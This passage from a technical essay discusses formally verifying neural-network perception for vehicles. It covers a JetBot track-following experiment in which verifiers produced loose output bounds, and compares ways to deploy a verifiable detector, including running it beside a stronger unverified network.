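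Bukhari and colleagues also acknowledge the lack of real guarantees for unseen data. Robustness can be proved around an image in the dataset, but the vehicle's camera will capture different images. Proving robustness around each new camera frame would solve this only if the verifier were fast enough to run in the vehicle.

Verifiable training may use up network capacity needed for the main task. Mao and colleagues found that very tight interval bounds are not generally necessary for robustness, which suggests that some of this loss is avoidable. Changing the pooling layers in a runway detector lowered mAP by less than a point. A larger verifiable network could also recover some accuracy, but it would take longer to verify.

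On present evidence, provability under lighting changes seems worth a loss of up to about one point of accuracy, if engineers have confirmed by measurement that the loss is no greater for small or rare road users. Losing three points or more in the main network would need evidence that damaging alterations are common, and no published road data seems to provide it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* is similarly moderate, proposing that training incorporate partial specifications "to the extent possible".

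### A small navigation project

Bukhari and colleagues tried to take one network all the way from data collection to formal verification. They used a JetBot, a small robot car with a camera, on a track made of LEGO road plates. The network had to find the centre of the track, and the robot used this point to calculate its motor commands.

They collected 385 images and reduced them from 224×224 colour to 112×112 greyscale to make verification easier. The network has two convolutional layers with one filter each, max pooling after both, and three fully connected layers. A final tanh function limits the two output coordinates. The network has about 234,000 parameters and 16,000 ReLUs, far fewer ReLUs than the runway detector of Cohen and colleagues.

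The property was that noise of up to epsilon in each pixel must not move either coordinate by more than a set distance δ. They trained one version normally and another with an additional loss for violating this constraint:

L = L_prediction + λ · L_constraint.

At each step, a PGD attack searched for the noise that violated the constraint most. The program then used fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, to convert the statement "if the noise is within ε, the output moves by at most δ" into a number that gradient descent could improve. For example, the truth value of "A and B" is the lower of the values for A and B. Another algorithm adjusted the weight λ during training so that neither loss dominated.

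On the attacked images, the constrained network satisfied the property far more often and predicted the track centre more accurately. But the loss contained no bound over the perturbation set, so the training method was a form of adversarial training.

Formal verification then failed for both versions. Bukhari and colleagues found α,β-CROWN unsuitable for a network that outputs coordinates unless they modified the tool. They installed four other verifiers through a common interface. Two rejected operations in the network, one stopped with an error, and ERAN returned "unknown" after five seconds. NNV, the remaining tool, produced these ranges for the track centre on one image, in pixels:

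| Noise | Ordinary network, x | Ordinary network, y | Constrained network, x | Constrained network, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smaller noise level is about a quarter of a grey level. Even at that level, the proved range for the track centre covers most of the image, and the constrained network's range is slightly wider than the ordinary network's. At the larger noise level, NNV could prove only that the track centre was somewhere in the image.

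Bukhari and colleagues interpret the wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to changes in its input, but loose bounds would produce the same ranges for a network whose output hardly changes. Their attack results suggest that loose bounds account for much of the width, at least for the constrained network.

They attribute part of the difficulty to max pooling and tanh, which many tools handle badly or not at all. The tanh is easy to avoid because it always rises with its input, so bounds on each output coordinate are equivalent to bounds on the value that enters the tanh. The property then becomes four linear inequalities on the network without the tanh. Average pooling could replace max pooling, and the loss could penalise the width of the output intervals computed by IBP. With only two outputs and 16,000 ReLUs, this network would be a good test of certified training for networks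 that predict coordinates, but nobody seems to have repeated the project with these changes.

The verification tools also added to the project's work, because some depended on outdated software and the researchers often had to convert the network and data into other formats. A manufacturer should therefore test its chosen verifier on an untrained network of the planned design before spending months on training.

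### Three ways to deploy a verifiable network

The most direct option is to use a verifiable network as the main detector. The proofs then apply to the bounding boxes that the vehicle acts on, and the vehicle needs no additional computing power. But if training for verifiability makes the network miss a road user, the vehicle will miss them too unless another sensor detects them. This option makes most sense where the task is narrow and the accuracy loss is small, for example in a low-speed shuttle on a fixed route.

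Another option is to run a small verifiable network beside a stronger unverified one, with the vehicle reacting if either detects a road user. The vehicle then misses a person only if both networks do. With the hypothetical figures from the break-even calculation, the results are:

| Arrangement | Missed on ordinary frames | Missed on perturbed frames |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified network alone | 1% | 30% |
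| Verifiable network alone | 4% | 5% |
| Both, with independent misses | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Both, with the greatest possible overlap | 1% | 5% |

Under this rule, which accepts a detection from either network, the pair never misses more road users than the stronger network alone, so there is no break-even share to reach. Even a verifiable network that missed 20% of road users on ordinary frames could reduce the number of misses but not increase it. Any proof that the verifiable network detects a particular person also holds for the pair.

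The disadvantage is more false alarms. If each network raises a false alarm on 1% of frames, the pair raises one on up to 2%. Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary braking as a hazard that needs its own safety requirement, so engineers cannot ignore the additional alarms. Requiring both networks to agree would reduce false alarms, but the pair could then miss up to 5% of road users on ordinary frames and up to 35% on perturbed ones.

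*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar division of work under ISO 26262. A complex AI component performs an ASIL D function, while a simpler monitor detects failures and triggers a safe state. The monitor is generated from a formal specification and verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. It needs its own information about the road. If it receives only the main detector's boxes, it may detect that a pedestrian's box has suddenly disappeared, but not that the detector missed a pedestrian from the start. DetectorGuard avoids this problem by giving its second network the camera image, although its guarantees for road users were weak.

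A manufacturer can also restrict verifiable training to selected parts of the system, but those parts have to form a complete path from a known input to a useful output. If engineers train only the last layers of a detector for verification, a proof would cover a set of internal feature values, but nobody would know whether every slightly darker image produces values inside that set. Checking this would require bounds on the earlier layers too, and those might be far too loose.

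A separate classifier for road signs is a better candidate. It takes a small crop of the camera image, and certified training already works at 64×64 pixels, though with low accuracy when there are many classes. The proof would depend on another network finding and cropping the sign correctly, so the perturbation set should include small shifts of the crop. A segmentation output that marks whether the area just ahead is occupied could also be verified on its own if its receptive field is small enough.

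Of the three options, the pair of networks looks best for a road vehicle today, because it can add proved detections while keeping all of the stronger network's detections. Its value depends on whether a small verifiable network can detect road users reliably with few enough false alarms. No published experiment has yet shown this on driving data.
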